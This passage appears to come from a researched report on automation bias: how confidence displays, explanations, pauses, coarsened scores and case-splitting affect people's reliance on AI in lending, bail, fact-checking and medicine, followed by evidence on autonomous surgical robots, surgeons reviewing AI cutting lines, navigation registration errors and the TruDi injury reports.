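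The study compared examinations from before and after clinics introduced the AI, without randomly assigning doctors to use it, so a change in the mix of patients or a heavier workload could also explain the result. It also can't establish that the doctors lost any skill. They may have got used to the software pointing out suspicious spots and searched less actively without it. Beck and colleagues cite research in which people who had worked with AI were less motivated and more bored when they went back to working alone. A doctor who is bored or waiting for a prompt may recover quickly, but one who can no longer recognise a subtle growth would need retraining.

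If the loss of skill is real, it makes the reliability paradox worse over time. After ten years of following a good overlay, a surgeon may miss its errors partly because she has stopped looking and partly because she no longer knows what to look for. One who trained with the overlay from the beginning may never have learned what to look for.

### When a missed error is not automation bias

Researchers often infer automation bias from mistakes people made while using a system. To show that the system caused the mistakes, they need to know how often people would have made them without it. Lyell and Coiera found that few of the studies they reviewed reported a statistically significant difference from a control condition.

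Jovchevski and colleagues describe an early aviation study that compared pilots using automated and traditional checklists in a 1992 simulation of an engine fire. The automated checklist gave an instruction to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% of the pilots using it did so despite contrary readings in the cockpit. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so the automation can't be blamed for all of the errors.

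A recent randomized trial of physicians lacks this kind of baseline. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases.

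Doctors given the unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given the planted errors. They named the correct diagnosis in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1%. After statistical adjustment, the gaps were 14 and 18 percentage points, and both were very unlikely to be due to chance. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the gaps would probably have been wider if everyone had.

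The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make doctors immune to bad advice. It can't show how much the bad advice lowered their accuracy, because no group worked without AI. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the group given bad advice diagnosed about 62% of the remaining cases correctly. If doctors working alone would also have got 62% of those cases right, the planted errors did no damage, and the whole gap came from the help the other group received. If doctors alone would have got 85% right, the errors misled many of them. The trial's published explanation for the gap is automation bias, but its design can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

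A proper baseline alone doesn't show whether a mistake counts as bias. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that the term applies only when the person had access to evidence against the system's output. They also exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload. If a bank gives an officer two minutes per file, it has made checking impossible, and calling the resulting errors automation bias wrongly blames the officer.

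Sometimes people don't know enough to recognise an error. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had garbled a number and about 77% of those in which it had copied a figure from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a valid figure. On another table, from BlackBerry, the AI's figure was correct and recognising this took similar technical knowledge. Only 21% of participants accepted it, which over-reliance would not explain. A warning not to trust the AI might have helped participants catch the rule-breaking errors, but it would probably have led even fewer to accept the correct BlackBerry figure.

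## Displays, explanations and training that change reliance

General warnings about an AI tend to make people rely on it too little instead of too much, so designers have tried changing what people see, when they see it, and which cases reach them.

### Confidence scores

Many systems can attach a confidence score to each output. If the scores are accurate, outputs marked 85% are right 85% of the time. A loan officer can then accept the system's outputs on files marked 95% and spend his time reviewing those marked 55%, which should reduce both kinds of error.

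Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested how wrong confidence scores affect people's use of AI advice. They gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles and a simulated AI that answered half of them correctly and labelled each answer as high, medium or low confidence. On eight puzzles the label fitted the answer, with high confidence for a right one or low for a wrong one. On seven it was reversed. People answered each puzzle before and after seeing the AI's advice. The advice raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label fitted and by 2 points when it didn't.

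The misleading labels led people to reject correct answers and accept wrong ones. People who had first answered wrongly usually adopted a correct answer if it was marked high and rejected it if it was marked low. People who had first answered correctly switched to a wrong answer more often when it was marked high.

AI systems tend to be overconfident, so it matters whether users can learn to correct for this. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people watched coloured dots move for one second. An AI then answered which colour had the most dots and gave a confidence score, and people judged whether the AI was right. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so people could do well only by learning what the scores meant. After each of the 50 trials, they were told whether the AI was right, which it was half the time.

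| Type of score | The AI was probably right when its score was | Accuracy of people's judgments, first 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Above 50% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | Above 75% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | Above 25% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | Below 50% | 42% | 69% |

People quickly learned to correct for a steady bias. Those using the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers at first and 19% by the end, when they accepted 92% of its right ones. Over-reliance and under-reliance fell in all four groups. But 44% of the people with reversed scores did not learn the pattern and mostly ended up ignoring the scores. In each of the other groups, less than 15% did not learn the pattern.

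These conditions made learning easier. People received 50 verdicts in about nine minutes, and someone who read the scores perfectly could have been right 97% of the time. A loan officer might wait years for 50 verdicts. What he learned could also mislead him after a software update. If he has learned to treat a score of 75% as a coin toss, he will rely too little on a new version whose scores are accurate, unless the bank tells him about the change.

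### Explanations

Designers have added explanations to software for medicine, lending and targeting so that users can check the reasons behind an output. A loan officer who sees that the model counted a one-off bonus as salary has grounds to overrule it. But a fluent explanation can persuade people to accept a wrong answer.

Cohen and colleagues found that the best format depends on the task. On their visual puzzles, the AI got six out of ten right. Students saw either its answer alone or its answer with a written explanation, a heat map of the parts of the image that influenced it, or a probability for each option. All four groups got between 53% and 61% right, much better than students without AI, but there were no reliable differences between the four.

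In another study, 80 students answered verbal logic questions from the American law-school admission test, again with an AI that was right on six out of ten.

| What students saw | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
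| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and language model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

In this study, the language model's explanations improved students' performance whether the AI's advice was right or wrong, and only students who saw the explanations were more accurate than the AI alone. These students still failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

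One possible reason for the difference is that readers can check a verbal argument against a verbal question step by step, but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. The probabilities were also a less reliable guide to errors on the verbal questions, because the language model often gave a very high probability to a wrong answer. The studies used different AI models as well as different tasks, so they can't establish which of these differences mattered most.

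This was also a one-step test, so a good explanation may have helped students by teaching them to solve the question rather than to judge the AI. A hospital choosing a format for a surgical overlay would have to test it on surgical images, because success with verbal logic is weak evidence that a format will work on images.

### Forced pauses and deciding first

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in *To Trust or to Think* that "cognitive forcing functions", which interrupt a quick decision, can reduce over-reliance on AI. Even without giving people new information, a pause may get them to use what they already have.

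In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) tested a forced pause on people answering science questions with AI advice. After each question, people learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Whenever the rating was above 8, they had to wait ten seconds after seeing the next advice before answering. The pause reduced over-reliance and improved their accuracy.

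When trust was below 5, the researchers tried a different delay, showing the message "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the advice appeared. This had little effect on accuracy or reliance. Having to look at advice for longer may help a person notice a problem before accepting it, but waiting for the advice to appear gives someone who already doubts the AI no reason to believe it.

Making people record their own answer before they see the advice is another way to interrupt a quick decision. This should prevent anchoring, but it may make people more reluctant to change a wrong answer.

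Having people decide before they see the AI's output does not reliably prevent over-reliance. Doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments always made their own diagnosis first, yet they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, varied the order in an experiment with loan specialists. In a random 10% of cases, the specialists saw the AI's output before the application instead of after it. In another random 10%, they did not have to estimate the applicant's chance of repaying until they had seen both. Neither change had a systematic effect on their decisions.

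### Support that depends on the user's trust

If people with high trust accept too many errors and people with low trust reject too much good advice, the same display is unlikely to suit both. Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried adjusting each person's support to their latest trust rating.

1. The person answers a question alone, then sees the AI's answer and confidence score.
2. If the person's trust is below 5, the software adds a short explanation supporting the AI's answer.
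3. If it is above 8, the software adds one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong.
4. The person gives a final answer, learns the correct one and rates the AI again.

The researchers tested this on members of the public answering science questions and on doctors diagnosing invented patients, with 20 to 30 people in each group. The need for it was clearest among the doctors. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct diagnoses that contradicted their own, compared with 40% at other times.

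To measure the overall effect, Srinivasan and Thomason added the share of wrong advice that people accepted to the share of right advice that they rejected. Supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-arguments reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Accuracy improved by 8% to 20%. These figures cover only cases where the person and the AI disagreed, so the improvement across all decisions would be smaller. In both settings where the researchers combined supporting explanations with counter-arguments, the combination gave better overall results than either alone.

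Most of these experiments used a simulated AI, but the method also worked with a real language model. When their trust was low, people rejected 44% of the model's correct advice with the method and 65% without it. When their trust was high, they accepted 42% of its wrong advice with the method and 56% without it.

Doctors who always saw supporting explanations made less accurate decisions than those who saw none. The adaptive version made people wait 15 seconds before answering after it showed a supporting explanation, so some of its benefit may have come from the delay.

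A hospital would find the method hard to copy because it needs a trust rating and a verdict after every case, and surgeons usually have neither. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from people's earlier interactions with the AI instead, but their best estimates correlated at only about 0.5 with the ratings people gave. High trust can also be justified. If an AI is far more accurate than its user, showing the user a counter-argument will mostly lead them to reject good advice.

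### Training

Training people would be simpler than changing the software, if it worked. Dreyfuss and Hoong reviewed earlier research on training people out of biased judgment and concluded that most such training has little effect unless it is very extensive, such as a course in statistics. Any benefit also tends to be limited to the subject people trained on. The trial in Pakistan of doctors trained in AI can't show whether the training helped, because all of them had received it.

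Practice with feedback on one particular system looks more promising. Li and Steyvers' participants learned within minutes how to interpret an overconfident AI, without being taught about automation bias. A bank could have new loan officers judge the model's recommendations on old files and show them the outcome after each one. The files would have to come from approved applicants, so the officers would get no practice at recognising mistaken rejections. The officers might also need to repeat the exercise whenever the model changed.

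### Grouping scores into fewer categories

Dreyfuss and Hoong change the AI's output to suit the way people already use it. In "calibrated coarsening", a bank replaces a detailed score with a few categories and chooses the boundaries deliberately. The simplest version has two categories:

1. The bank converts the model's score into a probability that the applicant will repay.
2. It works out the lowest probability at which it would approve a loan if it had only the model to go on. This is 50% if wrong approvals and wrong rejections cost the same, and 90% with the losses in the earlier loan example.
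3. The loan officer sees only whether the applicant is above or below that line.
4. He reads the application and decides.

Showing only a category instead of the model's score discards information, so it could help only someone who was using that information badly. Suppose a loan officer averages his own estimate with the model's, although the model already accounts for everything he knows and his best decision is to follow it. Suppose also that scores above 50% average 75% and scores below 50% average 30%, and that he uses these averages when he sees only whether the score is above or below 50%.

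| Officer's estimate | Model's score | His decision with the full score | His decision with the category | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 55% | Reject (average 47.5%) | Approve (57.5%) | Approve |
| 65% | 40% | Approve (52.5%) | Reject (47.5%) | Reject |
| 20% | 95% | Approve (57.5%) | Reject (47.5%) | Approve |

In the first two rows, the category makes a borderline score look stronger, which offsets the excessive weight he puts on his own opinion. In the third row, the category makes a very strong score look weaker and leads him to the wrong decision. Whether coarsening helps depends on which kind of case is more common.

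Dreyfuss and Hoong tested five displays on 149 American loan specialists with an average of 12 years' experience. Each specialist judged 50 real applications, ten with each display. The researchers knew whether each borrower had repaid. The specialists earned the same bonus for a correct approval as for a correct rejection, so their best strategy was to approve an application when the chance of repayment was above 50%.

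| Display | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| No AI | 68% |
| Full score | 70% |
| Above or below 30% | 69% |
| Above or below 50% | 74% |
| Above or below 70% | 67% |

The 50% boundary worked better than every other display, and the specialists decided about 7% faster with it than with the full score. The other two boundaries worked no better than having no AI, so simplifying the score was not enough by itself.

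The improvement came mainly from approving good borrowers whom the specialists would otherwise have rejected. Coarsening therefore reduced under-reliance by getting people to follow the AI more closely, but it didn't help them spot its errors. Following the AI more closely improved decisions because the AI had all the information in the application and more, and would have been right 82% of the time alone. An officer who has information the AI lacks, such as that a local factory is about to close, needs to know whether the model's score is 51% or 99%, and the category hides this.

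The benefit also varied between people. Compared with having no AI, the 50% boundary raised men's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and women's by 2.6. When the specialists could choose a display, 69 chose the full score, 45 a category and 35 no AI at all. Dreyfuss and Hoong estimate that choosing a boundary for each person would add another 2.5 points. They registered a second experiment, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction* (2025), to adapt the display to each underwriter's past decisions.

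### Dividing the cases

Even with the best display, the loan specialists were less accurate than the AI alone. Where the law allows it, a bank could let the AI decide some cases and leave its specialists only those they are likely to judge more accurately than the AI.

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised January 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky worked out where to draw the line for fact-checking. They asked 1,501 people whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and showed them an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was true. People could search the web, but the AI could not.

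The researchers then compared people's accuracy at each probability with the AI's own. If the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true, and its probabilities are accurate, it will be right 90% of the time by answering "true". At 50%, it will be right half the time, while people were right 62% of the time. People did worse than the AI whenever its probability was below 33% or above 69%, so the best rule was to let the AI decide those statements and send the rest to people.

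A second experiment, with 2,000 people, tested this rule against the alternatives.

| Who decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People, without AI | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People, with one of three levels of probability | 72.5% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without its probability | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest with its probability | 74.9% |

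Dividing the statements between the AI and people gave the best results and cut the average time people spent per statement from 45 seconds to 20. Showing people the AI's probability on the statements left to them added almost nothing, because the AI was unsure about those. The three levels did only as well as the exact probability, unlike the two categories in the loan experiment. One likely reason is that the fact-checkers could find information the AI lacked, while the loan specialists could not.

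Agarwal and colleagues also looked at why people did badly when the AI was confident. Participants gave the AI's probability roughly the right weight but were too sure of their own judgment. Of the statements they rated as definitely false, 29% were true. Encouraging them to trust the AI more would not have addressed this overconfidence.

The gain over letting the AI decide everything was only 1.6 percentage points, and it depends on accurate probabilities. An overconfident AI would decide cases that it should hand over, and nobody would review them. Even with accurate probabilities, the AI would be wrong on about 30% of the statements it rated at 70%. A bank that loses nine times as much from a default as from a lost customer would need different cut-offs.

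In most institutions, people decide which cases to leave to the algorithm by overriding it when they disagree. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied how well judges do this when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The judges worked in an American city where an algorithm estimated each defendant's risk of misconduct and recommended release or detention. The data run from October 2016 to March 2020, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of the recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

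A judge who releases fewer defendants will usually see less misconduct, even if she chooses badly whom to release. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen which 70% to release. On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges.

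Angelova and colleagues found that about 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose their overrides no better than chance. The other 10% did better than the algorithm, and their overrides were also fairer.

The better and weaker judges had similar demographics, politics and years of experience, though the weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by unrelated events. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent felony while on pretrial release, they released fewer of the next defendants they saw, but the better judges did not. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on relevant facts that the algorithm left out, such as drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

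A court or bank would therefore learn little from a person's seniority about how well they override an algorithm. It would need to measure whether each person's overrides improve on the algorithm's decisions, which is difficult when nobody can observe what a detained defendant or a rejected borrower would have done. The study measured judges against an algorithm in ordinary use, so it doesn't show how useful the judges would be if the algorithm developed a serious fault.

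### Long use, real stakes and time pressure

Apart from the bail study, most evidence on these remedies comes from sessions of about an hour or less. A doctor who thinks again when she sees a counter-argument on her first day may click past such arguments after a year. Srinivasan and Thomason saw a possible sign of this within 30 questions. When the AI was overconfident, people who saw counter-arguments every time did worse in moments of high trust than people who never saw any, perhaps because the first group had stopped reading them carefully.

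The stakes were also low. The loan specialists earned ten cents for each correct decision, and nobody could reprimand them for a default. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied real bail decisions, using the fact that judges received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation to be lenient raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. The recommendations had this effect even when the algorithm's risk predictions stayed the same, as Camner McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?*

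Albright's results fit the idea that a recommendation protects judges from blame if the decision goes wrong. In a real bank, a display such as "above 50%" might protect loan officers in the same way, and so change their decisions for reasons that Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment could not detect. Field experiments can detect such effects. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment with loan officers.

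Remedies that slow people down are hard to use when time is short. A ten-second pause would use up all the time Patriot operators had to veto the computer's solution. *Self-assessment in machines boosts human Trust* (Warmsley, Choudhary and colleagues, 2025) tested a faster method, in which an image classifier issued a request for help when it was likely to be wrong. People had five seconds to decide whether to step in, after which the classifier's answer stood.

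The researchers compared two versions of the classifier, both 80% accurate. One used its ordinary probability scores to decide when to ask a person for help. The other used a second neural network trained to predict whether the classifier's answer was right. People trusted the second version about 40% more, and the team's performance was about 5% better. But each of the two rounds had only eight participants, and the pictures showed things like cats and ships. A person asked for help could see the right answer at a glance, which an operator looking at an ambiguous radar track cannot do.

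## Surgeons, patients and surgical robots

Most surgical robots in hospitals move only when a surgeon moves them. She works two hand controls at a console, and the robot's arms repeat her movements on a smaller scale inside the patient. *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, a 2026 review, rates most commercial systems at Level 0 for autonomy, meaning they have none. Surgeons used the best-known system, the da Vinci, in about 3.15 million operations in 2025 (Yee, Oh and colleagues, 2026, *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*). The machines are getting better sensors, and the da Vinci 5 received European clearance for force feedback in September (Nordqvist, 2026, *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*).

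A surgeon using a robot like this mainly has to trust that it will follow her hands, and she can usually see on the screen when it doesn't. She has more to calibrate when software also makes judgments, such as where to cut.

Surgeons want AI guidance more than they use it. In *Robotic vs. laparoscopic surgery at the operational level* (Chen, Wang and Sarin, 2025), 20 of 55 surgeons ranked AI-assisted navigation or guidance as the new robot function they wanted most. *Are we developing the right intraoperative AI assistance?* (Badaloni, Kuiper and colleagues, 2026) found that surgeons expected AI guidance to be very useful, especially for identifying anatomy, but that few used it routinely. Many surgeons will therefore form their first impression of these tools without having seen how the tools fail.

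Some robots already cut bone in knee replacements or reshape the cornea in laser eye surgery without the surgeon's hands on the controls, but they typically follow a plan made by a surgeon. Robots that decide what to do next inside soft tissue are still mostly in laboratories. *Occupancy Network-Guided Autonomous Robotic Partial Nephrectomy* (2026) counts only three earlier studies in which a robot removed a tumour-like mass by itself. One robot peeled a rubber tumour off a soft pad, another cut around flat shapes on a pig's tongue, and the third cleared blocked airways, where leaving some tumour behind is acceptable. None removed a solid tumour with a margin of healthy tissue around it, which is the usual aim of cancer surgery.

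### Robots that operate by themselves

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built SRT-H, a robot that carries out one phase of a gallbladder removal. In a normal operation, the surgeon exposes the duct and artery that lead to the gallbladder, then clips them shut and cuts them. The robot does the clipping and cutting, which involves 17 separate tasks. It succeeded in all eight trials, but its failure rate could still be as high as 31%.

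The software has two layers. A planner chooses the next step and states it as an instruction in ordinary language, and a second model turns the instruction into movements of the robot's arms. If a movement goes wrong, the planner issues a correction. A person can also correct the robot by speaking to it, though nobody had to in the eight trials. DOTmed, a medical news site, gives "move the left arm a bit to the left" as an example of a spoken correction.

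A supervising surgeon can check a written instruction before the robot moves. But she could agree with "clip the duct" and still not know whether the robot had found the right tube.

The trials used pig gallbladders and livers outside the body, which don't move with breathing or bleed when a cut goes wrong. The researchers made some tests harder by adding dyes that looked like blood and by changing the robot's starting position. Still, tests on eight organs are weak evidence for the comparison made by Axel Krieger, who led the research, between the robot and a self-driving vehicle that can "navigate any road, in any condition", as GDN Online reported.

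Descriptions of such work can omit these details as they spread. In *Rapid AI Integration in Surgery Raises Safety and Governance Concerns*, a viewpoint published by the American College of Surgeons, Jacobs (2026) writes that AI-trained robots have performed gallbladder removals "without direct human intervention". A surgeon who knew SRT-H only from a sentence like that would probably think it could do the whole operation on a patient.

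In September 2026, Yee and colleagues reported testing a surgical robot on live rabbits. They had trained it on 849 recordings of surgeons removing rabbits' appendixes with ordinary hand-held instruments fitted with motion sensors. The robot then operated on four other rabbits, using two arms to grasp and lift the appendix and cut it with an electric current. It completed three of the four operations. A robot that fails three-quarters of the time would still complete at least three out of four operations in about one such test in twenty.

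Yee and colleagues do not claim full autonomy. A surgeon supervised the robot and told it when to move to the next phase, because the software meant to recognise the phases from video stopped working properly with the endoscope used in the live operations. An operator also had to permit the cutting current.

Two of their findings bear on how far to trust test results. They compared 31 versions of the software in a simulator, and the versions whose movements best matched the surgeons' recordings tended to be less safe when they controlled the simulated robot. Giving the software extra training on recordings from dead rabbits did not change any of its decisions in live ones. The rabbit result concerns training rather than testing, and a different robot from SRT-H, but it is a reason to be cautious about assuming that bench results will hold in a living body.

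### Humanoids under a surgeon's control

Humanoid robots removed gallbladders from two live pigs in 2026, but they had no autonomy during the operations. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes how a senior surgeon controlled the robot from a console while watching through a headset.

| | SRT-H | Rabbit operations | Humanoid operations |
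|---|---|---|---|
| Who controlled the instruments | Robot | Robot | Surgeon |
| Who chose the next phase or step | Robot | Surgeon | Surgeon |
| Tested on | Eight pig gallbladders outside the body | Four live rabbits | Two live pigs |
| Completed | Eight | Three | Two |

Surgeons did the clipping in both pigs with conventional instruments because no available clip applier fitted the humanoid. Clipping is part of the phase that SRT-H automates. The surgeon spent 56 minutes at the controls in the first operation and 32 in the second. The team had to recalibrate or reposition the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. In the second pig, the team dealt with some leaked bile and slight bleeding from the liver.

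When the researchers commanded the humanoid to trace a circle 80 millimetres across, the tip of its instrument was typically about 10 millimetres off. Established surgical robots are accurate to about one millimetre. A surgeon can work with such a machine because she watches the tip and keeps correcting it. Software replacing her would have to make those corrections itself, so two successful operations under her control are little evidence of what the robot could do alone.

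A hospital manager who read only UC San Diego's announcement, *Surgeons Use Teleoperated Humanoid Robots to Perform Live Surgery*, would trust the humanoid too much. The announcement says two humanoids performed the second operation side by side. According to the paper, a second humanoid briefly held the camera and some tissue during the first operation, and people did most of the assisting in both. The announcement also quotes a surgeon on the team saying the humanoid is as precise as an existing surgical robot. In one of the paper's exercises, moving rubber rings between pegs, it was about as accurate as a research version of the da Vinci. In a harder exercise, surgeons took nearly five times as long with the humanoid as with a commercial da Vinci, and made about six errors instead of one.

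### Whether surgeons catch a wrong cutting line

If a surgeon is the safeguard against a guidance system's mistakes, it matters how many she catches. Morais, Godbole and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *Surgical Endoscopy* and summarised in STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026), an item in a newsletter for surgeons. They showed 19 surgeons still frames from 20 points in robotic gallbladder operations, with lines suggesting where to cut. The lines supposedly came from an AI, but it was a mock-up, so the researchers could decide which lines were wrong.

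The surgeons accepted 60.6% of the wrong lines and 76.9% of the correct ones. These percentages correspond to the following counts.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct line | 123 | 37 |
| Wrong line | 43 | 28 |

The surgeons' sensitivity was d′ = z(0.769) − z(0.606) = 0.74 − 0.27 = 0.47, so they could tell correct lines from wrong ones only slightly better than chance. With only 71 wrong lines, the true d′ could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Their criterion c was about −0.50, so they leaned towards accepting.

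The surgeons' judgments were right 65% of the time. Accepting every line would have been right 69% of the time, because 69% of the lines were correct. Of the lines the surgeons accepted, 74% were correct, so a surgeon's approval raised the chance that a line was safe to follow by only five percentage points.

A real product would presumably be wrong less often. Suppose it suggests 1,000 lines, 5% of them wrong, and surgeons accept correct and wrong lines at the same rates as in the experiment.

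| | Suggestions | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 950 | 731 | 219 |
| Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |

The surgeon would accept about 30 of the 50 wrong lines and reject about 219 correct ones, so more than nine in ten of her rejections would be mistaken. Her review would reduce the share of wrong lines among those she follows from 5% to 4%. The acceptance rates might also change. If people check a reliable system less, as the reliability paradox suggests, she would accept more than 30 of the wrong lines.

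Following a wrong line is a more serious mistake than rejecting a correct one. A surgeon who rejects a correct line can look again or cut where she would have cut anyway, and may lose only time. If she follows a wrong line, she may cut a duct she should have left alone. If following a wrong line did nine times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, then by the earlier threshold formula she should follow a line only when she is more than 90% sure of it. The surgeons in the experiment accepted 72% of all the lines they saw, although nearly a third were wrong.

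It is uncertain how far this carries over to an operating room. A surgeon looking at a still frame can't settle a doubt as she normally would, by pushing tissue aside, watching how it moves or looking from another angle. She also knows nobody will be hurt, which may make her less careful. But during an operation she has less time to examine a line and many other things to attend to. The researchers' wrong lines may have been easier or harder to spot than real software's mistakes. Surgeons also differ over the best place to cut, so some of the 37 rejected lines may have been correct but not what the surgeon reviewing them would have chosen.

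As in the trial of doctors in Pakistan, the results don't show how much of the problem is automation bias, since a surgeon might have drawn the same wrong line herself. Showing other surgeons the same lines, labelled as a colleague's suggestions, would help to show how much the AI label mattered. The distinction makes little difference to the patient, since the wrong line goes uncorrected either way. STITCHES concludes that developers should test guidance tools for automation bias before surgeons use them on patients.

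A tool that talks might be even harder to judge. In another study that STITCHES summarised, targeted prompts made an AI's narration of gallbladder surgery sound more like a surgeon's but did not make its safety checks reliable, so a surgeon who judged the tool by how it spoke would trust it more without good reason.

### Checking a navigation system against the body

A navigation system shows the surgeon where her instrument is in relation to things she can't see, such as a nerve behind bone, so its errors are harder to spot than a wrong cutting line drawn on visible tissue. The system matches a scan taken before the operation to the patient on the table, a step called registration. If the match is off, the positions on the screen are wrong too. Most robots carry out their plan without independently checking the registration, according to *Mini-review on human-centered assurance in robot-assisted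 orthopedics and neurosurgery* (Cho, Zou and colleagues, 2026). Unless the system or the surgeon notices the error, the screw or implant goes in the wrong place.

The surgeon's basic check is to touch a tracked pointer to a landmark she can identify with certainty, such as a ridge of bone, and see whether the screen shows the tip in the same place. If it doesn't, she registers the patient again.

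This check can pass when the registration is wrong. Suppose the scan is matched perfectly at the landmark but rotated around it by 3 degrees. The error grows with distance from the landmark, and at a distance r it is

2 × r × sin(1.5°)

The rotation causes no error at the landmark, but ten centimetres away the error is about 5 millimetres, which could be disastrous near the spinal cord or a major artery. Touching several landmarks far apart would reveal the rotation, but the surgeon may have only a small area exposed, and she usually can't yet reach the place she most wants to check.

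In some spine and pelvic operations, the system matches flat X-ray images to a three-dimensional scan, and the surgeon judges the match by eye. In 2023, Cho and colleagues tested several ways of displaying the match for robotic spine surgery. People could tell larger errors from smaller ones better than chance, but not well enough to verify a match reliably. A later experiment on the pelvis had similar results. As with the cutting lines, a hospital would be wrong to count on people to spot nearly all errors.

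Software alone isn't enough either. An automated check that Varnavas and colleagues published in 2015 failed in more than 6% of cases, even within the narrow application they had designed it for. Displays that overlay the scan on the patient have done better where both are three-dimensional. Fotouhi and colleagues (2020) found that virtual mirrors helped surgeons line the two up more precisely, and Geshvadi and colleagues (2025) developed a display that shows how confidence in the registration varies across the surgical field. In the rotation example, the surgeon could use such a display to see that the system is trustworthy near the landmark and doubtful further away, and adjust her trust accordingly.

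Some robots have virtual boundaries that stop an instrument from entering a dangerous area. These don't protect against a bad registration, because the robot uses the same registration to position the boundary. If the registration is off by 5 millimetres, the boundary around an artery is too. A surgeon who relaxes because the boundary is on is relying on the same measurement twice.

Cho and colleagues think surgeons should help test these checks under realistic conditions, since people behave differently when they believe more is at stake. In the AI-equipped robots they reviewed, the surgeon generally still has to turn an AI recommendation into a command for the robot. This step slows the work but gives her a moment to compare the recommendation with what she sees.

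### The TruDi reports

The best-known allegations that a navigation system misled surgeons concern TruDi, which is used in sinus surgery. The FDA received eight unconfirmed reports about TruDi before its maker added machine learning, and at least 100 afterwards. A Reuters investigation carried by Tuoi Tre News found reports of at least ten injured patients between late 2021 and November 2025. Most of the reports allege that the system misinformed surgeons about where their instruments were inside the patient's head. In one case, the surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the patient's skull. In another, fluid from around the brain reportedly leaked from the patient's nose.

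Two patients had strokes after a carotid artery was allegedly injured during surgery, and both have sued in Texas. One patient's lawyer told a judge that the surgeon's own records showed he "had no idea he was anywhere near the carotid artery". If that is true, and if the screen showed the instrument somewhere safe, the surgeon may have had no warning that anything was wrong. Relying on the screen would be automation bias, in Jovchevski and colleagues' sense, only if he had evidence available that contradicted it.

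The other lawsuit alleges that the company, Acclarent, set a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of the new technology and added AI partly as a marketing tool. Reuters could not verify the allegations in either lawsuit. Acclarent denies them and says it distributed the system but did not design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which now owns Acclarent, told Reuters that the FDA reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi during operations in which something went wrong.

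Integra is right that a single report can't establish that the navigation system caused an injury. Injury to an artery is a rare but known complication of sinus surgery, with or without navigation, so some injuries will happen even when the system in use is perfectly accurate. The rise in reports doesn't establish that the AI version caused more injuries either, unless the number of operations is known. If surgeons used the AI version in 12.5 times as many operations as the earlier one, 100 reports would be the same rate as eight. Publicity about a product can also prompt people to report problems they would otherwise have ignored.

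The reports don't rule out the system as a cause of injuries, however. Many malfunctions probably go unreported, and a surgeon who never realises that the screen was wrong can't report it. To find out whether the AI caused an injury, investigators would need the system's record of where it placed the instrument and a scan showing where the damage was.

The difficulty extends well beyond TruDi. Reuters counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. Only 115 mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The other reports may have had nothing to do with AI, or the people who wrote them may not have known AI was involved. A surgeon who wants to base her trust in a device on its safety record will learn little from these reports.

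### What patients trust

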